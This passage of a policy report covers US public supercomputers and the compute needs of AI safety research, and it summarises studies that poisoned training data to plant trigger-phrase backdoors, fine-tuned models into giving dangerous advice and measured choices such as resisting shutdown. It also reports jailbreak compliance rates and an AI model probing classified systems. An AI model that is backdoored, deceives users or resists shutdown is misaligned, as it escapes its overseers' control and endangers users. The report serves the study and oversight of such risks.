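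Doudna will replace Perlmutter at NERSC in Berkeley. DOE's March chart also shows a small early version of Doudna, called Cech, on which users can prepare their programs, and an extension of Perlmutter's working life. NERSC has the most varied users of the three open-science centres, so it is the least likely to give most of a machine to one training run.

NNSA has ordered two more supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of its weapons laboratories. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is supplying the machines, which will use Vera Rubin GPUs. They will add to the government's AI computing, but NNSA will presumably reserve much of their capacity for nuclear weapons work, as it does with El Capitan.

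### Training times on the new machines

The next table gives estimated training times for the new machines, again assuming an uninterrupted run at 32 percent of the FP16 peak. The peaks for Equinox and Solstice are the speed per GPU multiplied by the planned number of GPUs.

| Machine | State in December 2026 | Peak FP16 (exaflop/s) | Days for the trillion-parameter example (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Days for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Days for Anthropic's next large model (a guess, 1.5 × 10^27) |
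|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | in service since 2022 | 15 | 290 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Lux | in service | 10 | 430 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Equinox | apparently not yet in service | 22.5 | 190 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Solstice with Blackwell GPUs | the 2025 plan | 225 | 19 | 80 | 240 |
| Solstice with Vera Rubin GPUs | the 2026 plan | 400 | 11 | 45 | 140 |

Lux is slower than Frontier in this comparison, though using FP8 could cut its training times by up to half. It would also make more sense to train a mixture of experts on Lux. It could train the mixture-of-experts version of the trillion-parameter example in 54 days at 32 percent of peak, or in about 100 days at the 17 percent that Dash and Wang measured on Frontier.

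In less than six months, Equinox could train some recent models that require under 10^26 FLOP. But it would be far smaller than the largest company clusters. Its peak FP16 performance would be less than a quarter of that of xAI's Colossus in 2024.

Solstice is the only one of these machines comparable in size to the clusters companies build. With Blackwell GPUs, it would have more than twice the FP16 speed of the first Colossus, and with Vera Rubin GPUs, four times. But companies will have larger clusters by the time it opens. If Nesov's guess about the training compute for Anthropic's next model is right, training it in six months at 32 percent of peak speed would take a cluster with a peak of about 300 exaflop/s, or 134,000 Blackwell GPUs used for nothing else. Anthropic would need that cluster, which is larger than the original design for Solstice, before Solstice opens.

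To run a training job on 100,000 GPUs, Argonne's engineers would also need systems for recovering quickly from failures, like those companies have built. No DOE machine has run one that large.

### Who pays, and who gets the time

DOE normally buys a supercomputer from a vendor, owns it and awards computing time through competitions. It is buying Discovery this way. Lux, Equinox and Solstice follow a newer model, described in DOE's October 2025 announcement as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". Wright said this model brings machines into service faster.

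Lux is the only one of the three with detailed public terms. AMD is investing alongside DOE, and Oak Ridge runs the machine for DOE. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) puts the whole deal, which includes Discovery, at $1 billion. Oak Ridge counts 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, half for the Genesis Mission and half for paying users. AMD uses some of the paid half to develop and test its own products and can bring in other partners, who may keep their results proprietary. Lockwood understands that AMD buys this time from Oak Ridge at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. The original announcement also included Oracle, but DOE dropped its references to the company around early 2026.

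A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period. Oak Ridge gives the example of a 400-node job that runs for 18 days. At 32 percent of peak performance, that job would provide about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the compute used to train Apertus-70B.

The split also limits what DOE itself could train. The government's half comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year, and a node sustains about 6.4 petaflop/s at 32 percent of its FP16 peak:

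1.75 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is a third of what the trillion-parameter dense example needs, so the example would use the government's entire share for three years. The mixture-of-experts version would take between a third and two thirds of one year's share, and many other Genesis projects would have to wait.

DOE's announcement of Equinox and Solstice names the partners (Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle) but doesn't give the price, who will own the machines or how computing time will be divided. Oracle also agreed to give DOE scientists immediate access to Nvidia GPUs in its own cloud. Lockwood thinks Equinox will be a "dedicated region", Oracle's term for a section of its cloud that it installs in a customer's building. In that case, Oracle might own the hardware, with DOE as one of its customers.

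Whether Solstice could train a frontier model depends on the size of DOE's share. If the partners divided the machine evenly, as with Lux, the government's half of the Blackwell version could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 160 days. With a tenth of the machine, the same run would take more than two years. DOE said scientists would use the two machines to "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", but not how large those models would be.

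### Genesis-Science-1

DOE has chosen not to train its first large language model on its own machines. On July 22, 2026, it announced Genesis-Science-1 with Arcee AI, an American company that trains open-weight models. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter" class model that will help scientists with long tasks, such as repairing old code or finding why a simulation stopped.

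Arcee has obtained the computing power and will do the pretraining and post-training. DOE's scientists choose the problems, supply data and tasks, and judge the results. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The company worked up to it through increasingly large training runs over six months. The new model will be part of the next Trinity generation.

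The model will learn partly in what the Department of Energy calls workbenches. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, each workbench reproduces a real research situation, including the code, data, logs, partial results and failures a scientist would have. The first workbenches cover old scientific code, experimental analysis, series of simulations, materials science and energy systems. The model will use approved tools in an isolated environment, and the system will record every command and code change. People will approve any decision that affects safety, security, publication or the use of computing time.

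This division of labour makes some sense. Apertus fell behind company models partly because its developers had not done reinforcement learning, which needs realistic tasks and reliable ways to grade them. DOE's laboratories have plenty of both. They have much less experience with large pretraining runs, whereas Arcee has done one recently.

The schedule is tight. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and demonstrations by the end of 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) asked the first contributors of pretraining data to deliver it by August 28, and the first contributors of post-training material by September 14. That left about four months for any pretraining, post-training and testing that depended on the new data. DOE still describes Genesis-Science-1 on its pages as a future model.

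Arcee has not said where the training takes place or how much computing it uses. DOE and Arcee are looking for outside partners who could add training or evaluation capacity, although DOE owns three of the world's four fastest supercomputers. Frontier, one of those machines, is probably fast enough. If an eighth of the model's parameters are active, pretraining would take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 68 days on Frontier. The obstacle is more likely its allocation and queue rules, which do not suit such a run. Lux would have suited the work better, but it opened four months after the announcement.

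DOE will benefit from this arrangement because Genesis-Science-1 will have open weights. A laboratory can run the model on its own computers, keep one version for years and adapt it to a narrow field without asking Arcee. Companies that sell access to closed models can't offer that. Arcee also argues that American institutions should have an alternative to the strong open models from China, because those institutions care who trained a model and under which country's laws.

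But DOE won't learn whether its own machines can do the pretraining, and its staff won't gain much experience of it. The model is also unlikely to be at the frontier. It specialises in science, and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. DOE has also invited other organisations to provide open-weight models, so it seems to see itself as a sponsor and user of models that others train.

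### The dispute over money

Gil argues that DOE already has the parts needed for the Genesis Mission and that joining them would create something new. The Department of Energy (2025) testimony to Congress cites the laboratories' infrastructure and scientific expertise, built up through decades of bipartisan funding. In February 2026, Gil compared the result to an "internet of science" and to a giant scientific instrument, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the ambition on the grounds that China is matching or passing the United States in publications, research facilities and some fields of technology.

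Critics reply that much of the money comes from other research. Genesis started without additional funding, according to Lockwood, and the executive order told the Energy Secretary to identify existing computers that could support it, not to buy new ones. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for Genesis. Lockwood points out that this included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific software programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment, both of which are older than Genesis. In March 2026 DOE offered another $293 million in competitive grants. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took this money from its own offices' research budgets, relabelled it and made the same scientists compete for it again.

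Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, called this a "Genesis tax" at a House hearing in June (Zhang 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Wright answered that the programme does not take money from the Office of Science's research, because AI tools are useful in every field. At the same hearing, he defended a proposed 54 percent cut to DOE's biological and environmental research and said the Genesis Mission would improve hurricane forecasts. In November, Gil also rejected reports that DOE was diverting research funds (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

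Both sides could be partly right. A fusion group that wins a Genesis grant still does fusion research, so the money stays in its field, as Wright says. But a group whose work doesn't need AI can't easily win one, and it loses out if the grants were paid for from its old budget. The critics have stronger evidence on the 2025 package, where the older programmes are easy to identify, than on the 2026 grants, where Lockwood reports an understanding rather than a document.

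The sums have since grown. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that DOE announced 278 funded projects at the first Genesis Mission Summit in July, where Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Microsoft added $60 million, two thirds of it in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years.

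Even $5 billion is not much for frontier-scale training. Anthropic spent nearly twice as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. DOE is also dividing its money among many projects. The largest grants in the March competition are $15 million over three years, enough for a research team that uses AI but far too little to train a leading model.

### Should the government train a frontier model itself?

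As Wright has presented the Genesis Mission, the laboratories can apply the best general models rather than compete with the companies that build them. Asked at the 2026 event what success would look like after a year, Wright named fusion, new materials and faster studies for connecting power plants to the grid. Wright also described much of the government's contribution in terms of energy, since AI needs electricity and American generation has barely grown in 20 years.

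Others have asked for a much larger public effort. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Supporters of such projects argue that the government should not depend on a few companies for a technology so important to national security. A public project would also let the government decide how to test a model and when to release it.

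The main difficulty is that, besides a machine like Solstice, a government team would need the companies' unpublished methods and experienced staff. It could get these quickly only by hiring from the companies or paying them to do the work. The commission recommended paying them, through long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

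## How much computing does AI safety research need?

Most AI safety research needs a tiny share of the computing that goes into a frontier model. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described below trained, altered or tested models, and each would use well under 1 percent of the Frontier supercomputer's annual capacity. The main exception is research on how full-scale pretraining shapes a model, because each experiment requires a frontier training run. Researchers can therefore do most kinds of safety research on public machines today, although some findings from smaller models may not hold for the largest ones.

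A year of Frontier is a convenient unit for comparing how much computing studies use. It is 86 million node-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 32 percent of peak speed. The lower figure of 22 percent applies to jobs that spread one model over thousands of nodes, which few safety studies do.

### Testing a model through its maker's interface

The cheapest studies send prompts to a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the researchers need money and an account but no GPUs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune models on those computers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included harmful requests with a trigger phrase, each paired with a compliant answer. The model learned to obey harmful requests that contained the phrase. Adding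 more clean data barely weakened the effect, so it depended on the number of bad examples, not their share of the data.

Simple tests take little computing even for the developer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 questions that offer an AI a choice between an aligned action, one that fits what its developers want, and a misaligned one, such as resisting shutdown. They ask each question in eight formats, so at roughly 200 tokens per prompt, a model reads about 6.7 million tokens. At two FLOP per active parameter per token for the forward pass, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about a second on Frontier. If the model instead worked as an agent on a thousand tasks of a million tokens each, the test would take Frontier only a few minutes.

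### Fitting a trillion-parameter model into memory

Researchers who run a model themselves first have to fit it into GPU memory. In FP8, each parameter takes one byte:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

The weights take up 1,000 GB. A Frontier node has four modules with 128 GB of memory each, or 512 GB in total, so two nodes can hold the weights. Each Lux GPU has 288 GB, so four are enough.

The model also needs working memory. As it writes, it stores some intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. If it has 100 layers and each stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, it needs 0.41 MB per token, or 41 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Two Frontier nodes could not hold one such conversation along with the weights, while four Lux GPUs could hold the weights and three conversations. Three Frontier nodes or one eight-GPU Lux node would be more practical.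 At three nodes per copy, Frontier has room for about 3,300 copies.

Because Frontier's chips lack FP8 units, a team might store the weights in BF16 instead. The weights would then take up 2 TB and barely fit on four nodes.

Dash and Wang estimate that fine-tuning a model of this size takes about 16 TB of memory, which would fill 32 Frontier nodes or seven Lux nodes. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added parameters. Even full fine-tuning would occupy only 0.3 percent of Frontier's nodes.

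### Running open-weight models, and Argonne's inference service

Much safety research consists of giving an open-weight model many prompts and studying its answers. Argonne's inference service lets scientists do this without setting up a model themselves. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe how it works:

1. A researcher logs in through Globus, an identity service that many universities and laboratories use, and sends a request in the same format as requests to OpenAI's models.
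2. A gateway checks the user's permissions, logs the request and passes it to a cluster that can run the chosen model.
3. If the model is already running, it answers at once. Otherwise the system submits a job to the cluster's queue, waits for nodes and loads the weights.
4. The model stays loaded until it has been idle for two hours.

Researchers with thousands of prompts can send them in one file, which the service runs as a separate job. In 2025 its models included several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, two models from the French company Mistral, models that read images, and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. The service ran mainly on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes. In its first ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users and generated more than 10 billion tokens, over 6 billion of them from 49 batch files.

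The service is suitable for testing what a model writes. A team that wants to record a model's internal calculations or change its weights needs its own allocation, because the service runs only functions that its administrators have registered in advance.

Such a team can also run its own service inside a batch job. In *ExaServe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this on up to 256 of Aurora's nodes, about 2 percent of the machine. They ran 3,072 copies of Llama 3 8B, which together handled 27,100 requests and 3.8 million prompt and answer tokens a second. At that rate, the copies would answer Tice and colleagues' whole question set, in all eight formats, in just over a second. The researchers also ran Llama 3.1 405B, with each copy split across two nodes.

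The work took a lot of engineering. At 256 nodes, one of the programs that manage the copies kept shutting down healthy processes because its time limits were set for a smaller cloud system. Having every node read the weights from the shared disks added more than ten minutes to start-up, so the team read them once and sent them over the network. Starting the service on 256 nodes still took about half an hour, which matters little for a job that runs for hours but is a nuisance for short experiments.

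Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training it does. In tests on Aurora, each node handled at most about 16,400 tokens a second, using about 9 percent of its estimated peak FP16 performance. At the same efficiency, Frontier would need about 16,000 node-hours to generate 10 billion tokens with a dense 405-billion-parameter model. Argonne's users generated about 10 billion tokens in ten months, mostly with smaller models.

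### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A common method is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as a programming language or a false statement.

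The cost depends on the model and the number of features, and DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful example. Its activations have 7,168 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. An autoencoder with a million features needs two large matrices, one to find the features and one to rebuild the activations, which have about 14 billion parameters together. By the rule of six, training one autoencoder per layer on 10 billion tokens would take

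6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^10 × 61 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Running DeepSeek-V3 itself to produce the activations would add less than 2 percent to that.

Storage may be the bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 61 layers would take up 8.7 petabytes. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility says its shared file system, Orion, holds over 600 petabytes, so a single study would fill about 1.5 percent of it. Researchers can avoid this by studying fewer layers, or by training the autoencoders while the model runs and discarding the activations.

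### Fine-tuning a model to have a flaw

Researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a flaw to test ways of preventing or removing it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Fine-tuning on such data can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

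The team tested whether they could confine the damage to a special mode. They took Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super straight after pretraining and trained it on invented documents saying that AIs may behave badly in this mode, which was marked by a new token. They then taught it to chat and trained it on the dangerous advice with the mode switched on. With the mode off, the model gave risky advice in 21 percent of answers, compared with 49 percent for a model that was not trained on the invented documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. A simpler method, telling the model in a prompt during fine-tuning that its job is to give harmful advice, worked as well or better.

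The project needed little computing. The invented documents, a refresher of ordinary text and the chat training came to about 860 million tokens, and the dangerous advice added few more. Even if every parameter were active for every token, the training would need 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about two minutes on the whole of Frontier. The project trained many versions of the model, but a hundred runs of this size would still take less than four hours.

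### Pretraining small models

Some safety researchers have to train models from scratch because they are studying how the training text affects the finished model. Tice and colleagues tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make a model behave like the AIs in them. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AIs behaving well in one model's training text and badly in the other's.

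Before any post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing the discussion of AI from the text cut the rate to 31 percent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9 percent, and adding ones about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent. These documents covered situations much like those in the test questions, which could have inflated the effect. But on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points, so the smaller differences are less certain.

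Each run took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. The rule of six gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per run, which implies that the GPUs ran at 32 percent of their peak speed, the same share as in the Oak Ridge test. A project of this kind costs less than many laboratory instruments. A contract worth $476,000 paid for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study of filtered training data whose model Tice and colleagues reused.

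Souly and colleagues trained many more models, 72 in all, each from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each setting. The researchers wanted to know how many malicious documents an attacker would have to slip into the training text to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Here the response was to write gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

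By the rule of six, the 72 runs took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, almost three quarters of it for the nine largest models. This is the most computing of any study here, but Frontier could do it in about 15 hours.

### The costs side by side

The next table converts these amounts into Frontier node-hours, assuming 32 percent of peak performance for training and 9 percent for running models. The interpretability row and the last row are calculations and do not describe actual safety studies.

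| Kind of study | Example | FLOP | Frontier node-hours | Share of a year of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the maker's interface | 4,174 questions in eight formats | about 10^18, on the maker's machines | none | none |
| Fine-tuning a flawed model | One 120-billion-parameter model (O'Brien and colleagues) | at most 6.2 × 10^20 | 350 | 0.0004% |
| Pretraining a small model | One 6.9-billion-parameter model (Tice and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13,000 | 0.015% |
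| Running an open-weight model | 10 billion tokens from a 405-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10^21 | 16,000 | 0.02% |
| Interpretability | Autoencoders for all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 | 5 × 10^22 | 30,000 | 0.035% |
| Pretraining many small models | 72 models (Souly and colleagues) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 140,000 | 0.17% |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | One run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 57 million | 66% |

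The 72 backdoored models would use less than a third of the smallest award INCITE usually makes. A single frontier-scale run would use 400 times that much.

### Safety studies on Isambard-AI

Britain has gone furthest in using a public supercomputer for safety research. Its main AI machine, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 and cost £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university advertises 21 exaflop/s of AI performance, about four times the chips' combined FP16 peak of 5.4 exaflop/s. The advertised figure presumably counts FP8 and the doubling that Nvidia claims for matrices half full of zeros. At FP16, Isambard-AI is about a third as fast as Frontier.

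Safety research was part of the plan for Isambard AI from the start. The grant terms in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description* list "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the machine's purposes. They also name as a user the government taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and studies their risks.

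The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) its own track on the AI Research Resource, the group of public AI machines that includes Isambard-AI. AISI decides how to divide that time among projects, so its researchers don't have to compete with biologists and engineers for it. The government has not published the size of AISI's share. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, but that total also covers the separate exascale programme.

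All three training studies above were done at least partly on Isambard-AI. Geodesic Research, a small British group, led the two studies on misbehaviour, with a co-author from AISI on each. AISI granted the computing time for the study of dangerous advice. It also ran the backdoor study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Some of the backdoor experiments ran on Baskerville, a smaller public machine at the University of Birmingham.

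These studies used little of Isambard-AI's capacity of about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Four runs of 20,000 GPU-hours each used 0.17 percent of it. If all 72 backdoored models had also trained there, they would have used about another 0.5 percent. By comparison, a project on language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

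AISI's own track matters because the ordinary routes are limited. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists one route open to researchers in general, which gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours, half of what one of Tice and colleagues' runs needed. Larger awards, of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, are for projects that fit the government's priorities for AI in science, which include medicine and nuclear fusion but not AI safety. An outside group could run or fine-tune models on an ordinary award, but it would probably need AISI or another sponsor to pretrain even small ones.

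### Safety studies on DOE machines

Comparable safety studies on DOE's machines are hard to find, although the hardware is clearly adequate. Geiping and colleagues used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP on Frontier to test their idea about reasoning, nearly as much as all 72 backdoored models took. Wang and colleagues showed that Aurora can run open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Argonne National Laboratory lists its inference service among the systems that support the Genesis Mission, a science programme. Neither Frontier nor Aurora has a track like AISI's.

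A safety team could apply to INCITE, but its request would often be too small. A study with four runs, like that of Tice and colleagues, would need about 52,000 node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of INCITE's usual minimum. The smaller grants that the facilities' directors can make would suit such a study better.

### Do small models tell us about the largest ones?

The main objection to relying on public machines is that the most worrying behaviour may appear only in the largest models, or only after reinforcement learning at the scale companies use. If so, smaller studies would miss it. Tice and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their models perform about as well as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and can't carry out long tasks or use tools. They are too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as sabotage or pretending to share the developer's goals during training.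 Their test questions measure which of two actions a model picks, and a capable agent might act differently.

Experiments on different model sizes give mixed evidence on whether safety research needs large models. In the backdoor study, model size hardly mattered between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the training text grew more than twentyfold across that range. This is a strong result for a simple backdoor, but 13 billion parameters is tiny next to a trillion. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

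O'Brien and colleagues found that their results did not transfer across model sizes. They repeated their experiment on models from the same Nvidia family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The method that had worked at 120 billion mostly failed on the smaller model. On the larger one, it reduced misbehaviour in general but barely reduced the dangerous advice. They had tuned the amount and type of text only for the middle model, so the differences may come from poor settings rather than size. Either way, a developer could not safely apply a method developed on a small model to a large one without testing it again.

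Repeating a test on a larger model is often feasible, however, because a scientist can study how the model behaves by running it, without having to train it. This includes behaviour that comes from a company's reinforcement learning, if the company releases the finished model's weights. The constraint is then access to the strongest models rather than computing.

Even experiments on training text don't always need a full pretraining run. In another run, Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the last billion tokens of training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15 percent of the time, against 13 percent for the model that had seen such examples throughout. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on a billion extra tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed Oak Ridge measured on 384 nodes, that would take about nine hours, which fits within one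 12-hour job on Frontier. The developer would have to release the model as it was before post-training, as Nvidia did with Nemotron.

Reinforcement learning is harder to study at full scale. O'Brien and colleagues ran a small version that rewarded models for giving dangerous advice. The models answered directly, without the long reasoning that companies now train for. The results varied a lot between random starting points, so a reliable study has to repeat each run several times.

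Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for this stage. If a run used 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under, it would take about 6 million node-hours on Frontier at training speed. Generating the model's answers is slower, and if that made up nearly all the work, the run could take 20 million node-hours. One run would therefore use 7 to 23 percent of Frontier's capacity for a year, several times a large INCITE award, and three runs would use up to 70 percent. Waiting in a batch queue would add to the time.

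Today's open-science machines are too slow for frontier-scale pretraining experiments. To measure the effect of a change in the training text, researchers have to train at least two models, one with the change and one without it. At 10^26 FLOP each, the two runs would occupy all of Frontier for about 16 months at 32 percent of peak, or nearly two years at 22 percent. Solstice could finish both in under three weeks at 32 percent of peak if DOE builds it with the 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs it now plans and the government gets the whole machine.

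## Can government scientists study frontier models independently of the companies that make them?

Government scientists can study open-weight models without asking the developer, but they can study the strongest closed models only on terms the companies accept. Since 2024, federal agencies have tested dozens of company models, and Los Alamos National Laboratory has run one on its own supercomputer. This work depends on voluntary agreements, and the agencies have published little of what they found. Computing power is rarely the obstacle, because most safety studies need little of it.

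### What independence consists of

Government scientists can have several kinds of access to a model. If they use the company's interface, they see only the model's answers, and the company can change or withdraw the model and may be able to read their questions. Scientists who hold the weights can record the model's activations, fine-tune it and repeat the same test a year later. As a middle option, a company may install its model on a government machine but only let scientists send it prompts.

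Government scientists need more than a model's weights to study it independently. They also need the freedom to choose what they test and to publish what they find, computing that the company doesn't control, and staff who know how to use it. A tester who may ask only about cyberattacks won't find out whether a model deceives its users. If the company or a security agency can hold back the report, nobody else can check the result. Most American projects so far have been independent in some of these ways but not in others.

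### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The main civilian testing body is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

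The centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't tell how much a model knows about weapons if it refuses to discuss them. Ordinary customers can't get these versions, so in this respect the centre has better access than almost any outside researcher.

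NIST did not say whether the centre receives the weights or only a private connection to the company's computers. Such a connection is enough to measure what a model can do when prompted, but not to examine its internal calculations.

The centre used to publish some of its results. Late in 2024, it and its British counterpart released reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre has since stopped, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

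The centre was most independent of a developer when it tested DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run itself, so the company had no say in the work. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. But the administration had chosen the subject, having instructed the centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models.

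The White House gained more control over the centre during 2026. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now its acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

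Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, ABC News reported in November. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not restore the missing reports. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

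NIST is also building a test that companies can't prepare for. The AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July 2026, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Private questions give a fairer result than public ones, which a model may have seen in training. They also let the government choose what to measure, but they show only how a model answers.

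### Tests for the security agencies

In June 2026 President Trump gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences or approvals.

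Thirty days is long enough to run large sets of questions, which take minutes of computing, and to have experts probe the model by hand, but it is short for research in which each experiment depends on the last, such as training a model to have a flaw, testing a remedy and repeating the test on new data. The order also covers only cyber ability. A model that deceives its users or resists shutdown would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to protecting AI and computer systems from attack.

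The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work almost entirely for government sponsors under contracts that limit outside work. They don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure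 buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would improve the checking but might not make the results public.

Before the framework existed, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government systems. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) compares the only public accounts, which come from a senator and an unnamed official. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. The official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders cannot determine which account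 is right, and the difference matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the model was.

### Nuclear-risk tests with Anthropic

NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons branch, tests models for nuclear weapons risks, which companies can't assess by themselves. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is *Restricted Data* from the moment anyone creates it. A company engineer can ask a model how to build a bomb but may not be allowed to know whether the answer is right. Someone with the proper clearance has to grade the answer, which may itself be secret.

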